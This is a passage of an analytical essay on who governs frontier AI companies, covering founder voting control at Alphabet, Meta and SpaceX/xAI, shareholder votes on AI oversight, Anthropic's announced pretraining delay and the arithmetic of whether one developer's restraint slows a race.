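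The council could not have stopped a product even if it had survived. Google's managers had chosen its members and could close it without a shareholder vote or a regulator's permission. Pressure from Google's staff ended the council, just as pressure from OpenAI's staff reversed Sam Altman's dismissal four years later. But Google's employees were objecting to this particular council, and many would probably have welcomed a stronger one with different members.

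### What Alphabet's board does about AI

Google DeepMind's head answers to Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, sit on that board and hold 27.4% and 25.3% of shareholder votes, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Together they have 52.7% of the votes but own only about 6% of the shares, because their Class B shares carry ten votes each and 45% of Alphabet's shares carry none.

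Neither Page nor Brin has a majority of Alphabet's votes alone, so other shareholders could decide a vote if the two disagreed. Unlike Zuckerberg and Musk, neither is chief executive. Pichai, who holds that post, has less than 1% of the votes, and a board with the founders' support could overrule or dismiss him. Alphabet's board could therefore constrain its management in a way that Meta's cannot, if Page and Brin wanted it to.

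Alphabet says that its full board regularly discusses AI strategy. In October 2025 it created a Risk and Compliance Committee, which oversees legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, including those from AI "as needed". The committee met once that year. The Audit Committee, which has the same three members, met thirteen times. The members, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, all come from finance or corporate management.

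The committee's listed duties are to review risks, monitor compliance, ask managers for information and investigate problems. They do not include halting a model, a power OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee explicitly has. Alphabet's full board could still halt a model under its general authority.

Alphabet also says that internal committees with members from "Google's senior management and our Board" oversee its management of AI risks. Independent directors may take part in this detailed work, or the only director involved may be Pichai, who is also a senior manager.

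### Zuckerberg's votes at Meta

Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chief executive and chair, and he had 60.8% of the votes in April 2026, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). Almost all of them come from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each:

(10 × 341.8 million + 0.6 million) ÷ (10 × 342.4 million + 2,196 million) = 60.8%.

He controls these votes with about 13.5% of Meta's shares.

As a controlled company, Meta is exempt from the requirement that a majority of its directors be independent, but it has chosen to have an independent majority anyway. Its board considers eleven of the twelve directors nominated in 2026 independent. This is better than using the exemption, but the directors still depend on Zuckerberg for their seats because they face election every year and he has enough votes to decide the result.

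Two committees of Meta's board share oversight of AI. The audit and privacy committee checks whether products, including generative AI, comply with the applicable rules. The risk and strategy committee, which Meta created in June 2025, advises on how to balance growth against risk. It met twice that year. One of its four members is Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm owned part of WaveForms AI, a start-up that Meta bought in 2025. The board decided that this did not affect his independence, but a venture capitalist with investments in AI has some reason to want the industry to grow quickly.

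A settlement with the Federal Trade Commission gives Meta's directors firmer duties on privacy. Members of the audit and privacy committee must meet the settlement's independence requirements, and the committee oversees the choice of an outside assessor who reviews Meta's privacy practices. Zuckerberg can't remove these duties with his votes alone, because the FTC can enforce them. The duties cover how Meta handles people's data, but they don't require directors to judge whether a new model is too dangerous to release.

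In 2024 Meta's shareholders voted on a proposal to let the lead independent director add items to board agendas over Zuckerberg's objection. Almost 60% of non-insider votes were in favour, according to SHARE, a Canadian group that campaigns for changes at companies on behalf of investors, but Zuckerberg's votes defeated the proposal. SHARE argued that without this power the board can discuss only what Zuckerberg, its chair, allows. That may overstate the problem, since directors can raise concerns informally and Meta's independent directors also meet without management. Still, the board is unlikely to vote on an AI safety concern that isn't on its formal agenda.

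### How shareholders voted on AI oversight

In June 2026 Alphabet's shareholders voted on a proposal to add oversight of AI to the Audit Committee's charter. SHARE had filed it for the United Church of Canada's pension plan. PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* reproduces the supporting argument that formal oversight would make harm less likely and reduce the cost of fixing any that occurred. Alphabet's board opposed the proposal, saying that the full board already oversaw AI with help from the new risk committee.

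The proposal won 3.73% of the vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a financial data company, estimates what outside shareholders thought by assuming that every Class B share voted with the board and removing those votes. The proposal received 461 million votes out of about 12,370 million cast, and Class B had 8,358 million, so its estimated outside support was

461 ÷ (12,370 − 8,358) = 11.5%.

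This is an estimate, because Alphabet doesn't publish results by share class and people other than its directors and executives hold about 8% of the Class B shares. But the proposal would have failed by a wide margin even if the founders had not voted.

By the same calculation, about 96% of outside shareholders' votes supported giving every share one vote, compared with 31% of all votes cast. Alphabet's outside investors clearly want more power over the company, but on this evidence, most of them would not use it to change how the board oversees AI.

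A proposal for a report on the data that companies use to train AI did better. At Alphabet it won 12.2% of all votes and an estimated 37.6% of outside votes. At Meta it won 10.2%, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, its support among Meta's other shareholders was at least

10.2 ÷ (100 − 60.8) = 26%,

and higher if some of them didn't vote. Meta's board had called the report unnecessary because the audit and privacy committee already oversaw the company's data practices.

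Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, thinks shareholders are reluctant to tell a board how to organise itself unless someone has identified a clear problem. It says investors may also have worried about overloading Alphabet's Audit Committee. That concern is reasonable, but Alphabet's solution was to put the Audit Committee's three members on a second committee as well. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026. The mix of proposals changed from year to year, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean investors became less worried about AI.

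The financial data company suggests that the oversight proposal succeeded before the vote, because Alphabet created its risk committee eight months earlier. The timing alone is weak evidence of this, since Alphabet faced many lawsuits and regulators and had plenty of other reasons to want a risk committee. Even if shareholders did prompt the change, it affected which directors review risks but, as far as outsiders can tell, not what Google released.

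### How xAI dropped its public benefit status

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of Delaware's public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment". According to The Decoder, Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its progress each year and to publish a report. These requirements gave outsiders no control over xAI, but the public would have learned something about how it was pursuing its purpose.

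xAI gave up the status in May 2024 without announcing it, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites a CNBC report based on state records. Musk was at that time suing OpenAI over its move away from its nonprofit mission. Even xAI's own lawyers apparently missed the change, because they still described the company as a benefit corporation in a court filing a year later.

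xAI's decision to drop its public benefit status shows how little protection that legal form provides when one person controls the company. OpenAI had to negotiate with two attorneys general when it changed its structure, while Musk could change xAI's by filing paperwork. The decision doesn't show that xAI became less careful, since the status required little of directors and Musk had the same control before and after.

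xAI merged with Musk's social network X in 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined business in early 2026. Even before SpaceX filed to go public, it was looking for new directors. Fortune (2026) reported that they were to help steer the listing and drive Musk's ambitions beyond rockets and satellites. That is a sensible brief for directors of a growing company, but it has little to do with checking AI models.

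Musk held 85.1% of the votes in SpaceX, according to its May filing, through 12.3% of the Class A shares and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each (investingLive, 2026). He would keep more than 82% after the offering, according to an amended prospectus in June (JBizNews, *Going Public, Staying in Command*, 2026). SpaceX also chose to be a controlled company.

Musk has more protection than Zuckerberg. Only holders of SpaceX's Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, chair or director, and he holds nearly all of those shares. Overseers of investment funds complained in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that "as a mathematical matter" Musk would have to vote against himself to lose his job. Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, although he could then replace them. SpaceX's directors don't appear to have the power to dismiss Musk.

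Most public information about SpaceX's board concerns Musk's power over it. Much less is known about which directors, if any, review xAI's models before release, or what they could do if they objected. The merger makes the directors' job harder because they now oversee xAI alongside a rocket maker, a satellite network and a social media company.

SpaceX also has a contract to supply Anthropic, a rival of xAI, with computing power for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Even if directors slowed the development of xAI's models, SpaceX would still be helping a competitor build its own.

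### Microsoft's ordinary board

Microsoft, by contrast, is a large AI developer without a controlling shareholder. It has one class of voting stock with one vote per share, and even its largest investors hold far less than a majority.

| Company | Who controls the vote | Share of votes | Share of stock | Who could remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | 52.7% | About 6% | The board, if the founders agreed |
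| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | About 13.5% | The board, but Zuckerberg could replace the directors |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Elon Musk | More than 82% after the offering | About 42% before the offering | Only Class B holders, which in practice means Musk |
| Microsoft | Nobody | – | – | The board |

Microsoft's directors could dismiss Satya Nadella, the chief executive, without a founder's support, which gives them more power than the directors of Alphabet or Meta have. But Microsoft's board doesn't appear to oversee AI very differently. Nadella also chairs the board, one of its committees covers responsible AI along with other public policy issues, and managers run the company's AI business. Microsoft has no equivalent of OpenAI's safety committee either.

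Microsoft's directors answer to the same kinds of investors who cast about a ninth of their votes for the AI oversight proposal at Alphabet, so they might find it harder than a founder would to justify a costly delay. Having an ordinary board also did not stop Microsoft from offering jobs to Altman and OpenAI's staff in November 2023. The directors probably saw the offer as a good way to protect Microsoft's investment.

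### Whether a founder can protect safety

Founder control could in principle make a company safer by preventing the amoral drift that Hart and Zingales described. A founder with most of the votes decides alone and can't blame anyone else for the harm. No bidder can buy the company without the founder's agreement, and no activist investor can force the founder to release a model early. Meta's board similarly defends Zuckerberg's voting control, saying it lets the company focus on the long term.

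A founder also bears only part of the cost of restraint. If Meta delayed a model and lost $10 billion in market value, Zuckerberg's 13.5% stake would lose about $1.35 billion and other shareholders would lose the rest. A founder who cared about safety could therefore be more willing to accept such a loss than a sole owner would be. A founder could also be more willing to spend heavily on a race for better AI, since other shareholders would bear most of the loss if it failed.

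Investors do not always want AI companies to go faster. Meta's shares lost $214 billion in value in October 2025 after investors became alarmed at its spending on AI, according to a shareholder proposal to end Zuckerberg's extra votes. Investors wanted Meta to spend less but could not force it to because of Zuckerberg's votes. They were worried about profits rather than safety, but lower spending would have slowed Meta's AI development.

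So a lot depends on what the founder believes. According to the *Book review*, Page once held that worrying about AI replacing humanity was "speciesist", which alarmed Musk. Page may have changed his mind since, but he still has more than a quarter of Alphabet's votes, and other shareholders have no practical way to take them away because of his views on human extinction.

Musk is the harder case for supporters of founder control. He has warned about the dangers of AI for years, helped to found OpenAI partly out of that concern, and has more power over his company than any other founder discussed here. Yet xAI gave up the modest reporting duty it started with, which suggests that a founder's concern about AI, even combined with complete control, does not guarantee strong safeguards. Musk might argue that he can protect the public better by building AI himself than by leaving it to people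 like Page, but outsiders have no way to hold him to that.

A founder's good intentions can also change faster than a company's charter. Zuckerberg could delay every powerful Meta model by six months, and shareholders could not stop him from doing so or from reversing the decision a week later. A founder who wanted restraint to last would have to give someone else the power to enforce it, as Anthropic's founders partly did with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

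### Who has stopped or delayed AI at these companies

In their 2026 letters to shareholders, Alphabet's chair and Meta's lead independent director both described new committees and the board's oversight of AI strategy and investment. Neither mentioned a model that directors had held back. This is weak evidence that directors never did so, since they may have delayed something in private, but neither letter contains anything comparable to Zico Kolter's testimony about delays at OpenAI.

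Government officials prompted the publicly known cases of restraint. In autumn 2025, Google removed its Gemma model from its developer platform, AI Studio, after a US senator complained that the model had invented serious criminal allegations about her. In 2024, Meta paused its plans to train AI on European users' public posts at the request of Ireland's data protection regulator, then resumed about a year later. Directors may have supported both decisions, but there is no sign that they prompted either one.

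These concessions were also fairly modest. Google withdrew one model from one platform, and Meta could keep training on other data. Neither case involved directors telling a founder or chief executive that a leading model was too dangerous to release, so nobody knows how Page, Brin, Zuckerberg or Musk would respond to that.

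## Whether one company's restraint slows the others

Even a board that holds back a dangerous model may only let a competitor release one first. Fried and Reiter expect this wherever some companies have guardians and others don't. Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 is a useful test of their argument, because the company said how long it would wait and forecasters then estimated what the wait would achieve.

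### Who decided on Anthropic's delay

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous body of data. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). For 14 days after training each new frontier model, it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), more than 100 technical staff moved from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety work such as alignment.

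Dario Amodei announced all this in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage on the delay, which begins "We recently decided" and gives two main reasons: better alignment and better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Amodei added that no incident had prompted the decision.

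The passage mentions neither the board nor the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Amodei is both a director and chief executive, so "we" could mean the executives, the board or both. Anthropic changed a plan to start in November, but nothing on the public record shows that a director or trustee asked for the change or that management resisted it, so on that record the delay is restraint by management.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic was showing restraint. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining a set of models and be moving its computing power to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. That risk should deter an outright lie, but it does less to stop a company from describing a pause it had already planned as caution.

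### The arithmetic of waiting

A capability arrives when the first developer reaches it. If the leader stops work for *d* days and the next developer is *g* days behind, the arrival date moves by at most

min(*d*, *g*),

the smaller of the two numbers. If the company that waits was not in front, the date doesn't move.

Suppose developer A would reach some dangerous capability on day 0, B on day 30 and C on day 90.

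| Who waits | A, B and C arrive on days | First arrival moves by | First to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, for 14 days | 14, 30, 90 | 14 days | A |
| A, for 42 days | 42, 30, 90 | 30 days | B |
| B, for 42 days | 0, 72, 90 | Nothing | A |
| A and B, for 42 days | 42, 72, 90 | 42 days | A |
| A and B, for 120 days | 120, 150, 90 | 90 days | C |

If company A waits six weeks alone, company B takes the lead and the last 12 days of waiting gain nothing. Whether B's lead matters depends on how careful B is. If A and B wait together, the delay is useful only until company C catches up.

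Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic will probably have less than a month of lead when it most wants to use it. A six-week pause would fit within a three-month lead but outlast a one-month lead by about two weeks.

The same limit applies to the whole American industry. In September, Amodei hoped in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that slowing down might gain "even an extra year or two". If every American developer stopped together, their lead over China would cover six to twelve months of that time. The rest would require Chinese developers to slow down too.

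They might slow down somewhat without agreeing to. Chinese companies train their own models partly on the answers of better American ones, a technique called distillation, and they may also steal methods. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, therefore expect an American slowdown to leave them with less to copy. If a follower loses *k* days for each day the leader waits, the limit becomes

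min(*d*, *g* + *k* × *d*).

If the leader waits 42 days, the gap is 30 days and *k* is one half, the follower arrives on day 51 instead of day 30. That is after the leader's wait ends, so all 42 days count. Anthropic's pause on general releases could delay followers in this way, because outsiders need access to a model to distil it.

One company's restraint can also speed up its competitors by freeing staff and computing power for them. Researchers who want to train the largest models may leave for a company that is still training them, and take what they know. Chips that the leader doesn't use may go to a competitor. SpaceX, for example, supplies Anthropic with computing power and also owns xAI. If such moves brought B forward by ten days, A's six-week stop would delay the capability by 20 days rather than 30. Anthropic has limited the loss of researchers by giving them other work.

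### How six weeks becomes two or three days

This arithmetic treats a wait as a complete stop, but Anthropic delayed only one training run. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026) reported this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and thinks it is slightly too low.

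The figure is so small because Anthropic's researchers can still test ideas during the six weeks, with help from the models they already have. The January run can use whatever they learn, so it should produce a better model than a November run would have. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls such stored-up progress an overhang, and warns that it lets a company catch up very quickly once a limit ends. The company's actual loss is the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers if it had been ready six weeks earlier.

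A rough calculation shows how large that loss would have to be. If research runs 6% slower for 42 days because the new model is late, the company loses

42 × 6% = 2.5 days

of progress. This only works backwards from the published result and is much simpler than the project's own model. It does explain how customers might get the next Claude nearly six weeks late while a more dangerous capability, several models further on, hardly moves.

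Later stages of training can also make up for a delay in pretraining. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, published figures for two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, that had almost the same pretraining score. They scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, as The Rupture Brief reported in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The whole gap opened after pretraining. Kaplan warned that if developers limit only pretraining, they will put more into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring answers, and that this "may be a more dangerous path". The warning also applies to Anthropic's own delay, though some of the staff it reassigned came from reinforcement learning.

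In the forecasts, the 14-day wait achieves more than the six-week delay, provided that Anthropic keeps to it for every new model, because it slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes there will be six more generations of Claude once that loop takes off, and finds the promise hopelessly inadequate. Six waits would add up to 84 days if research stopped during each one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get 37 days, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

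A limit on research itself would do far more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that developers use no more than 15% of their computing power to improve capabilities. In the paper's example, a company starts at 64%.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of one model starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
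| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | AI that fully automates AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year | The "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI | Larsen and Dean |

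The estimates come from one group or, in Gould and Bostock's case, from that group's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses that such medians are very uncertain. The ranking seems more reliable than the numbers because it depends mainly on whether a measure slows research or only one of its products.

A power to halt releases, like the one OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has, would therefore not be enough to delay a dangerous capability. Directors would also have to decide how the company uses its models internally and how much computing power goes into making better ones.

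### A model of the race

The standard economic model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

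A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's skill, the result is simple. Call the leader's advantage in skill Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up gets *s*(1 − *e*) by accepting defeat. It could instead cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ and win, which would be worth about *s* − Δ. It accepts defeat as long as the first amount is at least as large as the second, so the leader can afford safety of up to

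*s* = Δ ÷ *e*,

and never more than 1.

With an advantage of 0.2 and complete enmity, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. At an enmity of 0.2, the leader can be completely safe. Under complete enmity, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead, which is the same limit as in the arithmetic of waiting. The leader can exceed that limit when the runner-up is less hostile, because the runner-up would rather lose to a careful team than win recklessly.

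Armstrong and colleagues also found that having more teams can increase the danger, as can teams knowing more about each other's progress. A team that knows a competitor is just behind has a reason to cut corners. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took a related risk on 22 November when he published years of the company's pretraining scores. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he accepted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

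The model leaves out what Pachocki was hoping for, since its teams can't make agreements or use information to check them. It also assumes a single race with a single prize, in which each team chooses its safety once and nobody learns from the leader's work. Real developers watch one another for years and can respond to a rival's caution by being more careful themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Players who meet repeatedly can sometimes avoid that outcome by promising to cooperate as long as the other side does.

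The model's account of enmity is probably accurate. Musk sued Altman, Amodei left OpenAI to start a competitor, and all three lead companies that ask the public to trust them with AI.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI made the most ambitious promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. It pledged that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

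OpenAI could achieve more by keeping this promise from second place than the leader could by delaying. If B stopped competing in the example above, A's usable lead would grow from 30 days to 90, and A could spend all of it on safety without being overtaken. But the charter leaves OpenAI to judge whether a competitor shares its values and how close it is, and a company with investors and a planned stock listing has a strong incentive to decide that the pledge doesn't apply. There is no sign that OpenAI has considered invoking the pledge for Anthropic, even though *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic in September as winning the race.

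Other promises let a developer do less if its competitors do less. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm this, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework likewise made some of its protections depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

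Such clauses have a sensible rationale, because strict limits on OpenAI's own model prevent less harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from a competitor's. But the least careful developer then helps to set the standard for everyone. Suppose three companies' safeguards rate 10, 8 and 3 on some scale. A rule that requires only staying above the worst would let the first company fall from 10 to just over 3. OpenAI's requirement about overall risk should prevent so large a drop, but OpenAI's managers would judge whether it was met, and its safety committee would have to be willing to overrule them.

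Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. By late 2024, a footnote allowed the company to lower those safeguards if a competitor passed the same danger level without equivalent ones, provided it also acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The new policy separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped, careless ones would set the pace. It kept a narrower promise to delay if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

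That condition matches the arithmetic, in which only a leader's delay changes anything. It also lets Anthropic avoid delaying by deciding that it isn't ahead or that the risk isn't significant. In November Amodei wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he also wrote that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". That promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, but Anthropic itself would judge whether AI could be built safely.

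Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, points out that any conditional promise would require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and how they would respond, which companies rarely do. An unconditional commitment to stop for six weeks is easier to keep and to check, even if it achieves less.

### Whether a careful company should wait alone

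Writers on AI safety argued about this throughout November 2026 under the name SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). The essayist Scott Alexander opposed SURA and wanted to keep open what he called plan C. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) summarises plan C as the more careful companies going as fast as they can, building a lead, and using it to work on safety just before their competitors catch up.

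Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, gives the economic reasoning. Precautions cost time and money, so a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them. If the leading companies stopped now, the trailing ones would catch up and everyone would take greater risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not affect its views.)

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post put guesses to the same thought. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic gets there first and a 60% chance when somebody else does, giving up the lead costs 20 percentage points. That is a strong argument against stopping for good, and a much weaker one against a delay that fits inside the lead. Suppose that a delay would raise Anthropic's own figure from 80% to 85%, and that there is some chance *h* of losing the lead because of it. The delay is worthwhile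 when

5 × (1 − *h*) > 20 × *h*,

which means whenever *h* is below 20%. The disagreement is therefore partly about how far ahead Anthropic is, which outsiders can't measure well.

Plan C's own numbers also weaken the case for it. If CA23 is right that Anthropic will have less than a month of lead, years of speeding up the field would allow less than a month of extra caution. *Contra Scott on SURA* objects that the plan is equivalent to openly trying to dominate, since any developer can tell itself that it is the good one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone, and finds Alexander's reasons poor. Mowshowitz and Alexander both support a global pause, so they differ less in practice than their argument suggests.

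Irving defends a more limited stop. A company would halt its frontier training on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and products rather than dismiss them, and resume if nobody followed. This limits what the company can lose. Anthropic's delay is also temporary and also moves staff to safety work, but the passage announcing it does not make its length depend on what competitors do, and gives them no particular reason to match it.

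The delay may matter more than the forecast's two or three days, because the forecast measures only when capabilities arrive, not how well prepared Anthropic is when they do. Theft of Anthropic's next model would erase the company's lead at once, so six weeks spent protecting the weights could matter even if capabilities arrive at almost the same time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, distinguishes the ability to hold back from both progress on safety and the ability to judge risk. Holding back helps mainly if a company uses the time for the other two, and Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people suggests that it intends to.

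A company that delays a release on its own can also show others that investors may accept the wait. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. One day's trading in a newly listed stock is weak evidence, and investors might react very differently to a six-month delay. Still, directors at other companies can cite the rise when they are told that shareholders would never tolerate a delay.

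Amodei expects Anthropic's example to influence other companies mainly through recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and concedes that it works best when Anthropic is in front, which also speeds up the field. On this argument, a company that falls behind loses influence because it attracts fewer of the people its competitors want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws others into a race for superintelligence as well as a race for safety, and that this is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate. He also suspects that some candidates exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them because they want the job.

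### How rivals responded

Competitors have readily agreed that the industry should slow down. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed publicly with Amodei the same day he first called for a slowdown in September. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of these competitors, had publicly opposed the idea. Over the summer, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic now seemed to be competing to look careful, without slowing so much that customers would leave.

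Actual delays are harder to trace to a competitor's example. On the day Amodei's November essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", The Rupture Brief reported. That pause and OpenAI's slowdown in August both came before Anthropic's delay, so neither can have been a response to it. The September pause could have been a response to Amodei's essay that month, but OpenAI's own security failures that summer explain it at least as well. By early December, there was no public evidence that Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI had postponed a training run because Anthropic had. But a week is little time for a company to respond, and companies don't usually announce their training schedules.

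The clearest case of one company responding to another concerned disclosure. Twelve days after Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining scores, Kaplan published Anthropic's. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to pass a certain score until they can monitor their models' behaviour well enough. "We must establish a stopping point," he told an interviewer. Larsen and colleagues think such a limit would help, though less than limits on research would. They would want a third party to judge compliance.

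Kaplan's reply showed that the companies' scores aren't comparable, because each company measures its score on its own private code. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test. Until one does, the two companies can't reliably use the scores to tell which of them is ahead, and competition law limits what they can agree to. A board deciding whether to wait would therefore have to guess at *g*, the number that determines how much waiting can achieve.

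## What rivals have copied, and what law can require of every board

If the same rules bound every company, a board would not have to guess how far behind its rivals are. Rivals might adopt a careful company's rules voluntarily, or a law might require them to. So far, companies have copied safety frameworks far more than the structures for choosing board members.

### What spread and what didn't

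| Developer | Nonprofit or trust chooses most directors | Public benefit status | First safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Since October 2025 | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | No | No | May 2024 |
| Meta | No | No | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | No | No | February 2025 |
| xAI | No | Dropped in May 2024 | February 2025 (draft) |

Two people at the centre of OpenAI's 2023 crisis have since founded their own laboratories, and neither copied OpenAI's structure. Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 as a public benefit corporation, but according to news reports that year, her vote on its board outweighs all the other directors' votes combined. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, announced no nonprofit parent or trust. It said that selling no products until it had built superintelligence would protect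 it from short-term commercial pressure. Seeing what independent directors could do to a company may have made both founders wary of them, though most founders prefer to keep control anyway.

The public benefit corporation has spread a little further. When OpenAI explained in May 2025 why it was adopting the form, it described the structure as the standard for companies building AGI and gave Anthropic and xAI as examples, although xAI had dropped the status a year earlier. Founders give up little by adopting the form, because stockholders still choose the directors. Founder control has also spread, contrary to reformers' hopes. Anthropic's listing gave its founders the kind of voting power that Zuckerberg and Musk already had.

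Safety frameworks grew out of looser, voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies would have people inside and outside the company attack new models to find their weaknesses. The commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released. The companies meant them to last until regulation replaced them, but Congress has still not passed any.

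Two months later, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which named dangerous capabilities in advance and the protections each would require. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind the next May. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to publish their own frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in the days before the Paris meeting.

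In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organisations in the same field grow alike. Governments, or others that the organisations depend on, may compel them to adopt similar practices. Organisations may imitate a successful one when they are unsure what to do. Their professional staff may also bring the same training and standards to every employer.

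Imitation, shared norms and compulsion have all helped spread safety frameworks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no deadline, so imitation probably best explains why they adopted theirs. Shared norms also helped, since safety researchers move between the companies and the same outside evaluators advise several of them. Meta, Microsoft and xAI seem to have been mildly compelled, because they waited until a public deadline was about to pass. California and the European Union have since imposed legal requirements.

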